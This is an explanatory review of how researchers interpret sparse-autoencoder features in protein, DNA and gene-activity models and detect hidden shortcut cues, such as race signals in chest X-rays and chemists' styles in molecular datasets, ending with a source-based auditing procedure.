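Suppose Swiss-Prot marks 10 domains of one type, each 100 amino acids long. A feature is active at 20 amino acids, 18 of which lie in 6 of these domains. Precision is 18/20 = 0.9, recall is 6/10 = 0.6, and F1 is 0.72. If recall were calculated over amino acids instead of domains, it would be 18/1,000 = 0.018, and F1 would be about 0.035.

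That gap is why Simon and Zou count domains. One of their features activates on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It did so in all 45 test proteins that had this domain and nowhere else. Its recall was 0.011 when counted by amino acid and 1.0 when counted by domain. Counting by domain raises the recall of narrow features like this one, so a feature can have a high F1 without marking the whole domain.

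Testing 10,240 features against 433 concepts at five activation thresholds gives about 22 million scores per layer, and some will be high by chance. The researchers picked the best feature-concept pairs on 25,000 proteins and recalculated their scores on another 25,000, counting only pairs with an F1 above 0.5 both times. If closely related proteins ended up in both sets, the second test was easier to pass than it appears.

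In the best layer, 2,548 features passed, compared with 46 of the original activations. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the activations covered 15.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps its layout, and trained new autoencoders on the result. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched single amino acids. A scrambled network still produces a different set of numbers for glycine than for other amino acids, and an autoencoder can find that difference. A feature may therefore be correctly labeled "glycine" and still show nothing about what the model learned in training. The binding-site and domain features pass this control because they disappeared when the weights were shuffled.

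Sparse autoencoders match more concepts in larger models. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) tested two autoencoder designs on the 8-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. One design keeps the strongest features, and the other also arranges them in nested groups so that the early features have to capture broad patterns. Each design matched 233 of 476 concepts on the large model, compared with 95 and 72, respectively, on the small one.

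Most of the gain was in domains, where the large model's features matched about 76% of the concepts. The features matched only 5 or 6 of 37 short motifs, so even the better result covers some kinds of biology much more thoroughly than others.

These counts also depend on the autoencoder. Simon and Zou matched up to 143 of 433 concepts on the same small model, compared with 95 of 476 in the later study. A different autoencoder, another layer or a probe might still reveal a concept that no feature matches.

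Parsan and colleagues also checked how much information the autoencoder loses. ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from ESM-2's activations. Its predictions for 17 proteins were off by an average of 2.9 ångströms with the original last-layer activations and 3.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The features evidently kept most of what ESMFold needs, although an average over 17 proteins could hide a loss that matters for one of them.

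Features can also match database labels too easily if those labels are used in training. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary features often mix several concepts, so they reserve some features for named concepts from the start. The encoder weights for these features are a rescaled copy of a classifier trained on database labels, so each feature is close to a probe. These features are easier to interpret, but their agreement with the database no longer shows that the model separated the concepts by itself.

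### Descriptions written by language models

In the best layer of ESM-2, only about a quarter of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and across all layers the share was below 20%. Simon and Zou asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features. For each feature, they gave Claude database information on about 40 proteins, how strongly the feature was active in each, and the amino acids where it was active.

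They then tested the descriptions on proteins that Claude had not seen in the first step. Claude received a description and the new proteins' database entries, but not their activations, and predicted how strongly each protein would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

This is good evidence that many of the descriptions hold beyond the examples used to write them. It is weaker evidence about where in a protein a feature activates, because Claude predicted only the feature's highest activation in each protein. Claude also relied on database entries in both steps, so the descriptions may work less well for proteins with little information in the databases. The researchers left out features that rarely activated strongly, and those features could be the hardest to describe.

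Biohub has since used machine-written descriptions on a much larger scale. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), Biohub's ESM Atlas covers 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures. The atlas uses an autoencoder trained on the largest version of a protein model called ESMC. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, all with descriptions, and 64 are active at each amino acid. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a group of GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions, and count 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 binding sites for small molecules and 1,189 catalytic functions among them.

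In its overview of the autoencoders, Biohub calls the descriptions "agent-generated" but does not explain how anyone checked them or report how often they are right. Hu and colleagues tested the features by training a simple classifier to sort enzymes into 161 types using the features active in each protein. It was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a classifier that used runs of three amino acids and 80.5% for a standard search for similar proteins. The test did not assess the descriptions, because the classifier never used them.

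Hu and colleagues looked up the descriptions of the most informative features and found that they fitted known chemistry. The description of the best feature for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, was of a catalytic site typical of many hydrolases. But this feature scored 0.025 on a measure of shared information, and a feature that identified hydrolases perfectly would score at least 0.5. Sensible descriptions of a few top-ranked features also reveal little about the other 16,000.

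An auditor could run the same kind of prediction test on a random sample of ESMC's features. The auditor could then repeat the test, replacing each feature's description with another feature's, to see how much of the success comes from the description and how much from the database entries.

### Features in models of DNA and gene activity

Evo 2 also has an autoencoder, which expands its 4,096 activations to 32,768 features. Some of these activate on the protein-coding parts of genes, on promoters (where a cell starts reading a gene), and on viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) mention others that respond to the boundaries between introns, which a cell cuts out of a gene's transcript, and exons, which it keeps.

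Guntoro and colleagues searched the same autoencoder for features that were more active around antibiotic-resistance genes. The features they found were less consistent than the probes. The researchers also chose the features and plotted them on the same data, so they describe the results as candidates. A probe seems better for screening whenever labelled examples exist, because it is trained directly on the concept. The features might still help an auditor understand what a probe responds to. *Genome-Factory* (2026), a software library that includes autoencoders for DNA models, likewise calls this kind of interpretation an "initial step" and not a validated tool for discovery.

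The most thorough test of what labels mean used models of gene activity. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which take in a list of the genes active in a single cell and information on how active each one is. The autoencoders produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

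Kendiukhov used an autoencoder with 4,608 features for each of Geneformer's 18 layers, or 82,944 features in total, of which 419 never activated. He takes the remaining 82,525 as a sign that Geneformer represents at least that many concepts. But the total mostly reflects the autoencoder size he chose, and it may count the same concept once in every layer.

To label a feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and compared them with five databases of biological processes, protein interactions and gene regulation. A feature counted as annotated if these genes overlapped with at least one database entry more than chance would explain. By this standard, 45–59% of the features in each Geneformer layer were annotated, and 29–34% in each scGPT layer. Many of the labels look convincing. For example, one Geneformer feature was most active on genes involved in cell division, and another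 on genes that copy and repair DNA.

He then tested whether Geneformer's features also reflect which genes regulate which others, using data from cells in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Of the 100 genes he used, 48 encode transcription factors whose target genes are at least partly known. If the model represents regulation, turning down a transcription factor should change the features associated with its targets.

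Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised this to 5 of 48. None of the original three was among the five, so both results may be largely due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is in Geneformer, not the autoencoder. That may be right, but the test was rough. It used 20 cells per gene and an incomplete database of known targets, and an average of 2.5 features changed in each case. He didn't run it on scGPT.

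The result is still a reason to be cautious about features that look meaningful. A feature labeled "cell division" responds to genes that tend to be active together when cells divide, but the model may not represent what causes them to be active. A laboratory therefore can't conclude from the label that the model can predict what happens when a drug blocks one of those genes.

### What an unlabelled feature might be

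A label can come only from what databases or language models already contain. An unlabelled feature may be noise from the autoencoder's training, an artefact of data preparation, or biology that nobody has described. As with attribution, this is easier to check for photographs than for DNA. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and measured whether images or text drove each feature more. One image-driven feature responded to repeated patterns of many shapes and colours. The captions that activated it had little in common, but eight pictures were enough to show what it responded to.

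Hosokawa and colleagues found clear examples of artefacts in Cell2Sentence, a language model that receives a cell's active genes as a list of names. They used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts part of a layer's output from its input, and examined 20 randomly chosen features by hand. Seven responded consistently to particular genes or gene families. Many of the rest responded to fragments of the names, such as "SH" in TSHZ2 and TSHZ3, or a 2 at the end of a name.

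Someone who saw only the genes that activate the "SH" feature might think it represents a biological family. Even some of the seven features are doubtful, since one responds to the letter X in YBX1 and YBX3. An auditor could check whether such a feature also responds to unrelated genes whose names contain the same letters.

The share of features with a label depends heavily on what counts as one:

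| Model | Input | What counted as a label | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Protein sequence | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept | Below 20% |
| scGPT | Gene activity | Significant overlap with a database entry | 31.0% |
| Cell2Sentence | Gene names as text | A person's judgement of 20 features | 35% |
| Geneformer | Gene activity | Significant overlap with a database entry | 52.4% |
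| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | Protein sequence | A description by GPT-5 agents | 100% |

ESMC may still have mysterious features despite the last row, because a language model can write a description of anything. A process that also allowed the answer "unknown" would be more informative.

Sometimes a feature appears to be wrong because the database is incomplete. Simon and Zou found a feature that activates on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists the motif in the remaining protein. That protein had counted as a false positive in the F1 score because Swiss-Prot was missing the label. The same approach suggested binding sites in some bacterial enzymes for which Swiss-Prot marks none, but those suggestions still need checking.

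*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) takes a similar approach to unlabelled features. The researchers trained probes on a protein model's features to predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. Some of the features that were useful for prediction matched known causes, and the researchers treated the others as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. An unlabelled feature that helps predict a measured property is less likely to be noise, but it could still be an artefact, for example if most of the heat-stable proteins in the data came from a few related species.

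Kendiukhov tried to show that Geneformer's unlabelled features have biological content by checking which features they were active with. Between 95% and 98.5% of them belonged to a group that also contained labelled features. As he points out, this was almost inevitable, because each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which together covered nearly every feature. Only 2–3% of the unlabelled features formed clusters based on shared genes.

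Labels are also a poor guide to which features persist across layers. Most features from Geneformer's first layer had no close match beyond the next few layers, and 59.6% of these short-lived features were annotated. Fewer than 2% of first-layer features persisted through at least four layers, and only 3.7% of those were annotated. These persistent features may be important to the model or may be some technical constant, and auditors can't tell which from the databases.

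### Switching features off, turning them up and comparing models

Changing a feature inside the model and observing the output tests whether the model uses that feature, whether or not the feature has a label. Kendiukhov set 50 annotated Geneformer features to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output changed for genes that matched the feature's label and for all other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36, and the ratio was above 2 for 30 of the 50 features.

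Even if a label described its feature poorly, the effects of switching that feature off would probably be somewhat concentrated on the labelled genes. The label came from the genes on which the feature was most active, and switching the feature off directly changes only the positions where it was active. A fairer comparison would be to switch off other features that are equally active on those genes.

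The same test on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, which means no concentration. But Kendiukhov had set every gene's activity level to 1 instead of keeping the original values, so the model received an unrealistic input. The result is therefore weak evidence about scGPT's features either way.

Yan and colleagues show why tests that remove features from a model should also remove random features for comparison. Removing CLIP's image-driven features lowered the probability of the correct gender label for pictures of people from 0.834 to 0.785. Removing random features lowered it to 0.815, so about 40% of the drop did not depend on which features were removed.

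Steering means turning a feature up or down to see whether the output changes as the feature's label implies. Collagen, a protein in skin and bone, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found three features in ESM-2 that follow this pattern. They gave the model a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden amino acid. When they turned up the three features only at the position of the visible glycine, the model also gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Three other features that simply mark glycine affected only the position where they were changed.

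The difference between the two sets makes this test convincing, because the label "glycine at every third position" predicts an effect that "glycine" does not. The researchers chose this example because success is easy to measure. For a feature labelled as a binding site, it is much less clear how the output should change.

Parsan and colleagues steered a feature linked to hydrophobicity, the tendency of an amino acid to avoid water. This increased the surface exposed to water by 31.5% in ESMFold's predicted structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The exposed surface also changed when ESMFold still received the correct sequence, so the effect didn't come only from swapping amino acids. This result is for one feature and one protein, and they note that a simple probe might have achieved the same.

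Researchers can also steer unlabelled features, but then they have no label from which to predict the result. Steering would show that a feature affects the output, which makes the feature less likely to be pure noise, but an artefact can affect the output too. For example, Cell2Sentence may well use the letters "SH" to predict the next gene name.

Comparing the model with a copy whose weights have been shuffled helps identify artefacts of this kind. Gene-name fragments, like single amino acids, should still be detectable in the shuffled copy, so if an auditor finds a similar feature in both networks, there is good reason to suspect that it reflects the form of the input. The comparison can't reveal artefacts that the model learned from its training data, because shuffling removes those along with what it learned about real biology.

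The remaining test is whether the same feature appears elsewhere. The first comparison should be between two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random initializations, because Parsan and colleagues cite evidence that these can learn different features. A feature that only one of them learns may be an accident of training.

The evidence comparing different models so far mostly concerns overall patterns. Kendiukhov found that the features of both Geneformer and scGPT form groups with recognisable biological themes, although the models differ in design. He used the same procedure and databases for both, which would tend to make the results alike. For protein models, *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* reports features specific to protein families, and MIT News describes a separate study in which protein family was among the properties that features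 most often represented. Protein families are also among the easiest properties to label, since biologists have catalogued them for decades.

If an unlabelled feature closely matches one in a second model with a different design, it is unlikely to be an accident of training. But many protein models are trained on the same public sequence collections, so a quirk of those collections could produce the same feature in each. A match is more persuasive if the second model was trained on data that a different group collected by a different method.

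## Detecting cues that no reviewer would notice

Quirks in the training data do the most damage when they act as shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the available data but aren't what the developers meant the model to learn. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) reproduces a classic example, a classifier that recognised photographs of horses mainly by a photographer's watermark in the corner. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for unintended signals.

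### How a shortcut passes review

Training favours any pattern that reduces a model's errors, so a model trained to recognise horses may learn to rely on a photographer's watermark instead. Developers usually test a model on examples from the same collection it was trained on. Those pictures carry the same watermark, so accuracy looks excellent and falls only when the model gets pictures from another photographer. A heatmap can reveal a visible watermark sooner, but it doesn't alert reviewers to a cue they can't see.

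A radiologist might get a normal-looking X-ray, a reasonable diagnosis and a heatmap that highlights the lungs, and have no reason to object. An auditor therefore needs other evidence that a hidden cue is in the data, that the model has picked it up, and that the model's answers depend on it. There is strong evidence that medical images contain information about a patient's race and that diagnostic models pick up at least some of it, but it is much less clear whether their diagnoses depend on it.

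Some diagnostic models make more mistakes with some groups of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. Among patients who had a disease, the models wrongly reported "no finding" more often if the patient was Black, Hispanic, female or under 20. The labels came from clinical records, so they may repeat doctors' biases. But a model that recognised race and used it could also make such errors, and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray couldn't tell whether it had.

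### Race and the patient's records

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). They treat race as a social category, not a genetic one. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the main models reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 with new patients from the collection they were trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 with patients from a different collection. The abstract gives the second range as 0.91 to 0.99, but the 0.99 comes from a test on the same collection used for training. Models also predicted race from chest CT scans from other hospitals (AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90) and from mammograms (0.81).

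The researchers first checked whether facts in the patients' records could explain how the X-ray models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The labels from the radiology reports, which cover diseases and medical devices, reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, still far below the X-ray models.

They also held some of these factors roughly constant. Within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, the image models still scored 0.92 to 0.99. On X-rays with no finding, they scored 0.91 to 0.95, about the same as on the full set.

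These tests make it unlikely that the models mainly inferred race from weight or from a diagnosed disease. They don't completely rule out body build, because body-mass index is one number and an X-ray shows where the fat, muscle and bone are. However, a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, and the main text doesn't discuss why. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding many images, so the smaller training set may account for some of the drop. If it doesn't, patterns of disease help the models more than the labels alone suggest.

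An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays from another hospital system. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the study's training method caused the low score, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

### Filtering, cropping and covering the image

The researchers next altered the X-rays to find out where the cue was. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, describes the methods in more detail. For some tests, the researchers trained new models on the altered images, while for others they altered only the test images and used a model trained on unaltered ones.

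| Change to the X-ray | New model trained on altered images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest areas clipped, to hide dense bone | Yes | 0.95 to 0.96 for Black patients |
| Resolution reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | Yes | Above 0.95 |
| One of nine squares blanked | Yes | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one of nine squares kept | Yes | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Noise added | No | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Image blurred | No | 0.64 to 0.72 |
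| Regions highlighted by a heatmap covered | No | At least 0.67 |

The scores fell most when the model had not been trained on the altered kind of image. As with blanked thermal pictures, part of that drop may have occurred because the input was unfamiliar, so the result for covered regions is hard to interpret. An AUC of 0.67 shows that the highlighted regions didn't contain all of the cue, but not how much of it they contained. The preprint also gives a much higher figure for this test, above 0.86, and calls the decrease slight.

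The tests with single squares are more informative. Blanking one corner made practically no difference to the models' performance. It should have lowered performance if they had relied on a marker there, such as the letter that technicians place on the film to show left and right. The published paper adds that one-ninth of the image was usually enough for almost the same performance as the whole, but the preprint's figures support this only for squares in the top row, which scored 0.87 or 0.88. Those in the middle row scored 0.81 or 0.82, and those in the bottom row scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

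The frequency filters tested whether the cue was in the broad shapes or the fine texture. Software can describe an image as a sum of long waves, which carry the large shapes, and short waves, which carry edges and grain. A low-pass filter keeps the long waves and a high-pass filter keeps the short ones. Models trained on low-pass images did well until the filter left only the coarsest shapes. Models trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

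So neither the ribcage's overall shape nor the fine texture is necessary for predicting race. But because each filter had its own model, the results show that both scales contain information about race, but not which scale a model uses when it has the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature, region or scale responsible for the predictions.

### How radiologists do at the same task

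Many accounts of this research say that radiologists can't predict race from medical images as the models can, but they give little evidence. Clunie, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, state that radiologists "perform randomly at this task". They don't give the number of readers, images or correct answers, and Gichoya is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an article for MIT News, similarly reports that the most skilled radiologists can't predict race from chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues themselves describe radiologists' belief that the task is impossible as widely held but unspoken.

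It is plausible that radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, since they don't normally need to know it and get no practice in guessing it. This would be easy to test. Given 200 X-rays split equally between two racial groups, a radiologist who guessed at random would get about 100 right, and a score above about 114 would be hard to attribute to luck. The test would also show whether the cue is invisible to radiologists or only faint, but not whether they could learn to see it.

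### Image-acquisition settings as part of the explanation

Gichoya and colleagues write in their abstract that race detection is not due to "proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates", which is a stronger claim than their tests support. They trained models on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location and found that performance held up. That makes differences between machines or sites an unlikely explanation, but a technician using one machine still chooses the patient's position and the exposure. In the preprint, they write more cautiously that factors such as scanner settings "alone are insufficient" to explain the results.

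Later work attributes more of race detection to these settings. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by William Lotter as evidence that technical settings, such as the view, contribute heavily. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the X-rays enter through the back. For a patient in bed, staff often use a portable machine and take the picture from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If one group of patients more often arrives through the emergency department, the view will carry some information about race. Many hospitals follow the same practices, so a model that relies on them could still do well on another hospital's X-rays.

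Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether models need the structures in the image to identify race. They used only the number of pixels at each grey level, which does not show where the lungs or ribs are. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts were enough to identify race. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in average pixel values, but the full counts keep much more information than an average. Exposure and image-processing software change the grey levels, but so do the patient's tissues. The result is therefore consistent with an explanation based on imaging settings but does not prove it.

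In heart scans, the cue also seems to depend on more than the heart's shape. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) found that models predicted race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of Black and White volunteers, but less accurately from outlines of the heart alone. Outlines remove differences in brightness and texture, along with everything outside the heart, so this comparison can't show whether the models relied on a scanner setting or a difference in the surrounding tissue.

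Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to find the cues without listing candidates first. They trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays and selected the ones it confidently labelled White or Asian. An automated system compared small samples from the two groups, generated written descriptions of possible differences, and ranked these by how well they separated the full groups. It found that the White group had more implanted ports whose tubes ended near the heart, and more breathing tubes at a typical distance above the point where the windpipe divides. Seven of the ten top-ranked differences for the Asian group described normal findings.

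Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because two groups of images can differ in ways the classifier didn't use to separate them. They didn't remove the tubes from the images and rerun the classifier. The classifier was also right only about 75% of the time, so the more accurate models may use different cues. In Gichoya and colleagues' tests, labels recording whether a medical device was present were among those that reached at most 0.61.

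Acquisition settings and medical care therefore probably explain part of the models' performance, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. A direct test would match patients from each group on view, exposure, machine and reason for admission, then measure how far the AUC falls. The comparison would need an unmatched set of the same size, because a model trained on fewer images usually does worse anyway.

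### Whether diagnostic models use race

Training a model to predict race rewards it for learning the cue. To test whether diagnostic models learn it too, Banerjee and colleagues froze the weights of one and trained a new final layer, in effect a probe, to predict race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the group.

Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test with more precautions. They used only front views and one image per patient, randomly rotated and flipped the images during training, and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Their probe reached just 0.639 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.623 on X-rays from another hospital. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one precaution, but the gap suggests that ordinary choices in preparing the data strongly affect how much a diagnostic model encodes about race.

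They then compared three ways of preparing the X-rays. Lung masking blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Lung cropping cut the image to a rectangle around the lungs. The third method evened out the local contrast.

| Preparation | Race AUC, same hospital | Race AUC, other hospital | Diagnosis AUC, other hospital | Gap in diagnosis AUC between groups, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
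| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced the information about race while barely affecting diagnosis. This was true only of the other hospital's data; cropping made no difference on MIMIC-CXR. Masking removed the most information about race, but the gap between groups didn't shrink. If the models had made unequal errors because they recognised race, the gap should probably have narrowed. However, masking also made the diagnoses worse, which could have hidden a reduction in the gap.

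Sutariya and Petersen describe other research that gives a further reason for caution. Glocker and colleagues found that single-disease models encoded race about as much as a network trained only on ordinary photographs. That network had never learned to diagnose anything, so it couldn't have learned race as a diagnostic shortcut. The differences in diagnosis between groups also tended to disappear after the researchers accounted for age, sex and disease. Trafton, by contrast, reports that diagnostic models seem to use race, gender and age as shortcuts.

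Gichoya and colleagues say that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, although they acknowledge in the same discussion that their study established no new disparities. A probe can't show whether a model uses race when it makes a diagnosis. To test that, an auditor would have to change the information about race inside the model, or find pairs of patients who differ in race but little else, and check whether the diagnosis changes.

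### Recognising chemists by their molecules

Molecular data can also contain cues from the habits of the people who made the molecules. Laboratories favour certain ring systems and reactions, and often work on the same few proteins for years. A model that recognises a laboratory's molecules could therefore guess which protein they act on without learning why they act on it.

Blevins and Quigley tested this on ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements of how molecules affect proteins. They selected 1,815 authors, each with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules. They described each molecule with a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that record whether it contains particular small arrangements of atoms. They then used a classifier to predict an author from the fingerprint.

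The classifier's first guess at a molecule's author was right 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included a real author 60% of the time. Five guesses based on how many molecules each author had included a real author 0.15% of the time. Molecules with the same core structure never appeared in both training and test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by matching cores. The most recognisable author, Carrie Haskell-Luevano, works on large ring-shaped molecules with unusual amino acids, and the classifier named her first for 75.5% of her test molecules.

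People can sometimes recognise a chemist's style in a molecule. Blevins and Quigley got the idea when an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and recognised one as a colleague's. But a reviewer can hardly know 1,815 styles, and a molecule doesn't look wrong just because its maker is recognisable.

The second experiment tested whether the authors' styles help predict a molecule's activity, defined as a strong enough effect on a given protein. For each molecule, the author classifier produced 1,815 probabilities, one per author. A new model received these probabilities and an identifier for the protein, but not the molecule's fingerprint. The researchers compared it with models that received other information, using five random splits of the data.

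| Information the model received | AUC, mean and standard deviation | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight | 0.517 ± 0.043 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 ± 0.064 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 ± 0.067 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 ± 0.065 | 0.415 |

The difference between 0.652 and 0.656 is tiny compared with the variation between splits. Average precision, which depends more on how many of the top-ranked molecules are active, slightly favours the fingerprint. Both models are weak, though, and matching a simple model with an AUC of 0.656 doesn't show that author probabilities could match a much better one.

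It is also unclear how much of the 0.652 comes from the protein identifier. Some proteins have a higher share of active molecules in the database than others, so the identifier alone may be informative. The results table lists the molecular-weight model as also receiving the identifier, in which case the identifier contributed little. But according to the appendix, this model received only the molecular weight. If so, no baseline isolates the identifier's effect.

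### What the author probabilities still contain

Blevins and Quigley conclude that models can predict activity by inferring chemists' goals and favourite proteins. But when they trained simple probes to recover individual bits of a molecule's fingerprint from its author probabilities, the median AUC was about 0.9. The probabilities therefore contain much of the structural information they were supposed to leave out, which makes the conclusion harder to defend.

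Suppose a certain ring makes molecules bind to a protein, and only one laboratory uses that ring. The author classifier uses the ring to assign that laboratory a high probability. The activity model learns that a high probability for this laboratory, together with this protein, means "active". It would learn the same rule if the ring did nothing and the laboratory published more of its successes. We can't tell from the AUC whether the predictions depend on the ring's effect or the laboratory's publishing habits, because the author probabilities reflect both.

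This weakens the conclusion considerably. The first experiment still shows that a model can infer who made a molecule from the molecule itself. The second shows that a description based on a molecule's resemblance to the work of 1,815 authors works about as well as a fingerprint in this test. It does not show that the fingerprint model relies on the authors' habits, or that a model can predict activity without information about structure. Blevins and Quigley write that the activity model "never sees molecular structure at all", but this is true only of its direct input.

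Replacing the predicted authors with the real ones from the database would separate the two explanations better, because the real names reveal nothing about a molecule's structure beyond what each author's habits imply. An auditor could also group the molecules into 1,815 clusters by structure alone and train a classifier to predict the cluster. If the cluster probabilities predicted activity just as well as the author probabilities, authorship would have added nothing.

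The most direct test is to train on some authors' molecules and test on those of others. Blevins and Quigley recommend this but split the data only by core structure. Such splits leave different molecules by the same author in the training and test sets, so a model can still score better by recognising the author.

### A procedure that needs no view of the signal

Both audits suggest a method that works for inputs nobody can perceive, because it relies on records of where the data came from. The auditor starts by listing possible sources of leakage, meaning anything about how the data was collected that might reveal the label. For X-rays, the list might include the hospital, machine, view, exposure and reason for admission; for infrared spectra, the instrument, operator, date and sample preparation method; and for DNA, the laboratory, sequencing machine and species.

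Next, the auditor builds a source-only baseline by predicting the label from each source alone, without the signal. If the date of measurement predicts the label no better than chance, it is unlikely to be a strong shortcut by itself. The auditor also needs to test combinations, since two weak sources may be informative together. The source information has to come from the records, not from a classifier that reads the signal, or the baseline will have the same problem as the author probabilities.

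The auditor then trains a classifier to predict the instrument or laboratory from the signal, to check whether the signal reveals the source. The source can serve as a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the signal reveals it. If a laboratory's name predicts the label but nothing in the signal identifies the laboratory, a model that receives only the signal can't exploit that correlation.

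Suppose two laboratories each supply 1,000 infrared spectra of tissue. In the first, 80% of the samples are cancerous, and in the second, 20% are. A random cancerous sample comes from the first laboratory and a random healthy one from the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both come from the same laboratory with probability 0.32. A model that always gives the first laboratory's samples higher scores has an overall AUC of

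AUC = 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.32 × A

A is the model's AUC within a laboratory. If the model recognises only the laboratory, A is 0.5 and the overall AUC is 0.80. If A is 0.60, the overall AUC is 0.83. A developer who reported only the 0.83 would make the model look good, although it can barely tell cancerous from healthy tissue within either laboratory. An auditor can suspect this from the source-only baseline of 0.80 and confirm it by calculating the AUC separately for each laboratory.

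Finally, the auditor splits the data by source, so that no laboratory or instrument appears in both training and test data, and compares the result with that of a random split with the same size training set. Splitting scientific papers by author takes some care because authors collaborate. If three authors published a molecule together, all three have to be on the same side of the split, along with anyone else who published it.

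A drop in performance at a new laboratory doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. Different patients or a badly calibrated instrument could also cause it, even if the model had learned the right thing. The auditor can narrow down the cause by retraining with a few samples from the new laboratory, or by matching the labels within each source, much as Guntoro and colleagues matched resistance genes with others from the same genome. If the source no longer predicts the label after matching and the model's AUC drops to near chance, a shortcut is the more likely explanation.

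Good performance on data from a new source is also limited evidence that a model isn't relying on a hidden cue. Gichoya and colleagues' models predicted race from X-rays taken at hospitals they had never been trained on, so whatever cue they used was common to all of those hospitals. Testing on separate hospitals can expose a model's reliance on a local watermark, but not on a habit that technicians share everywhere.

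### Shortcuts that nobody thought to list

Every step of this procedure requires someone to name a possible source first. An auditor can't predict the label from the exposure setting if nobody suspected that the setting mattered, or if the software deleted it when saving the images. In their confounder tests on X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues tried body-mass index, disease, breast density, age, sex, bone and equipment, and could explain only a small part of what the models did. The settings that later researchers proposed could have been checked in 2022, but only by someone who had thought of them.

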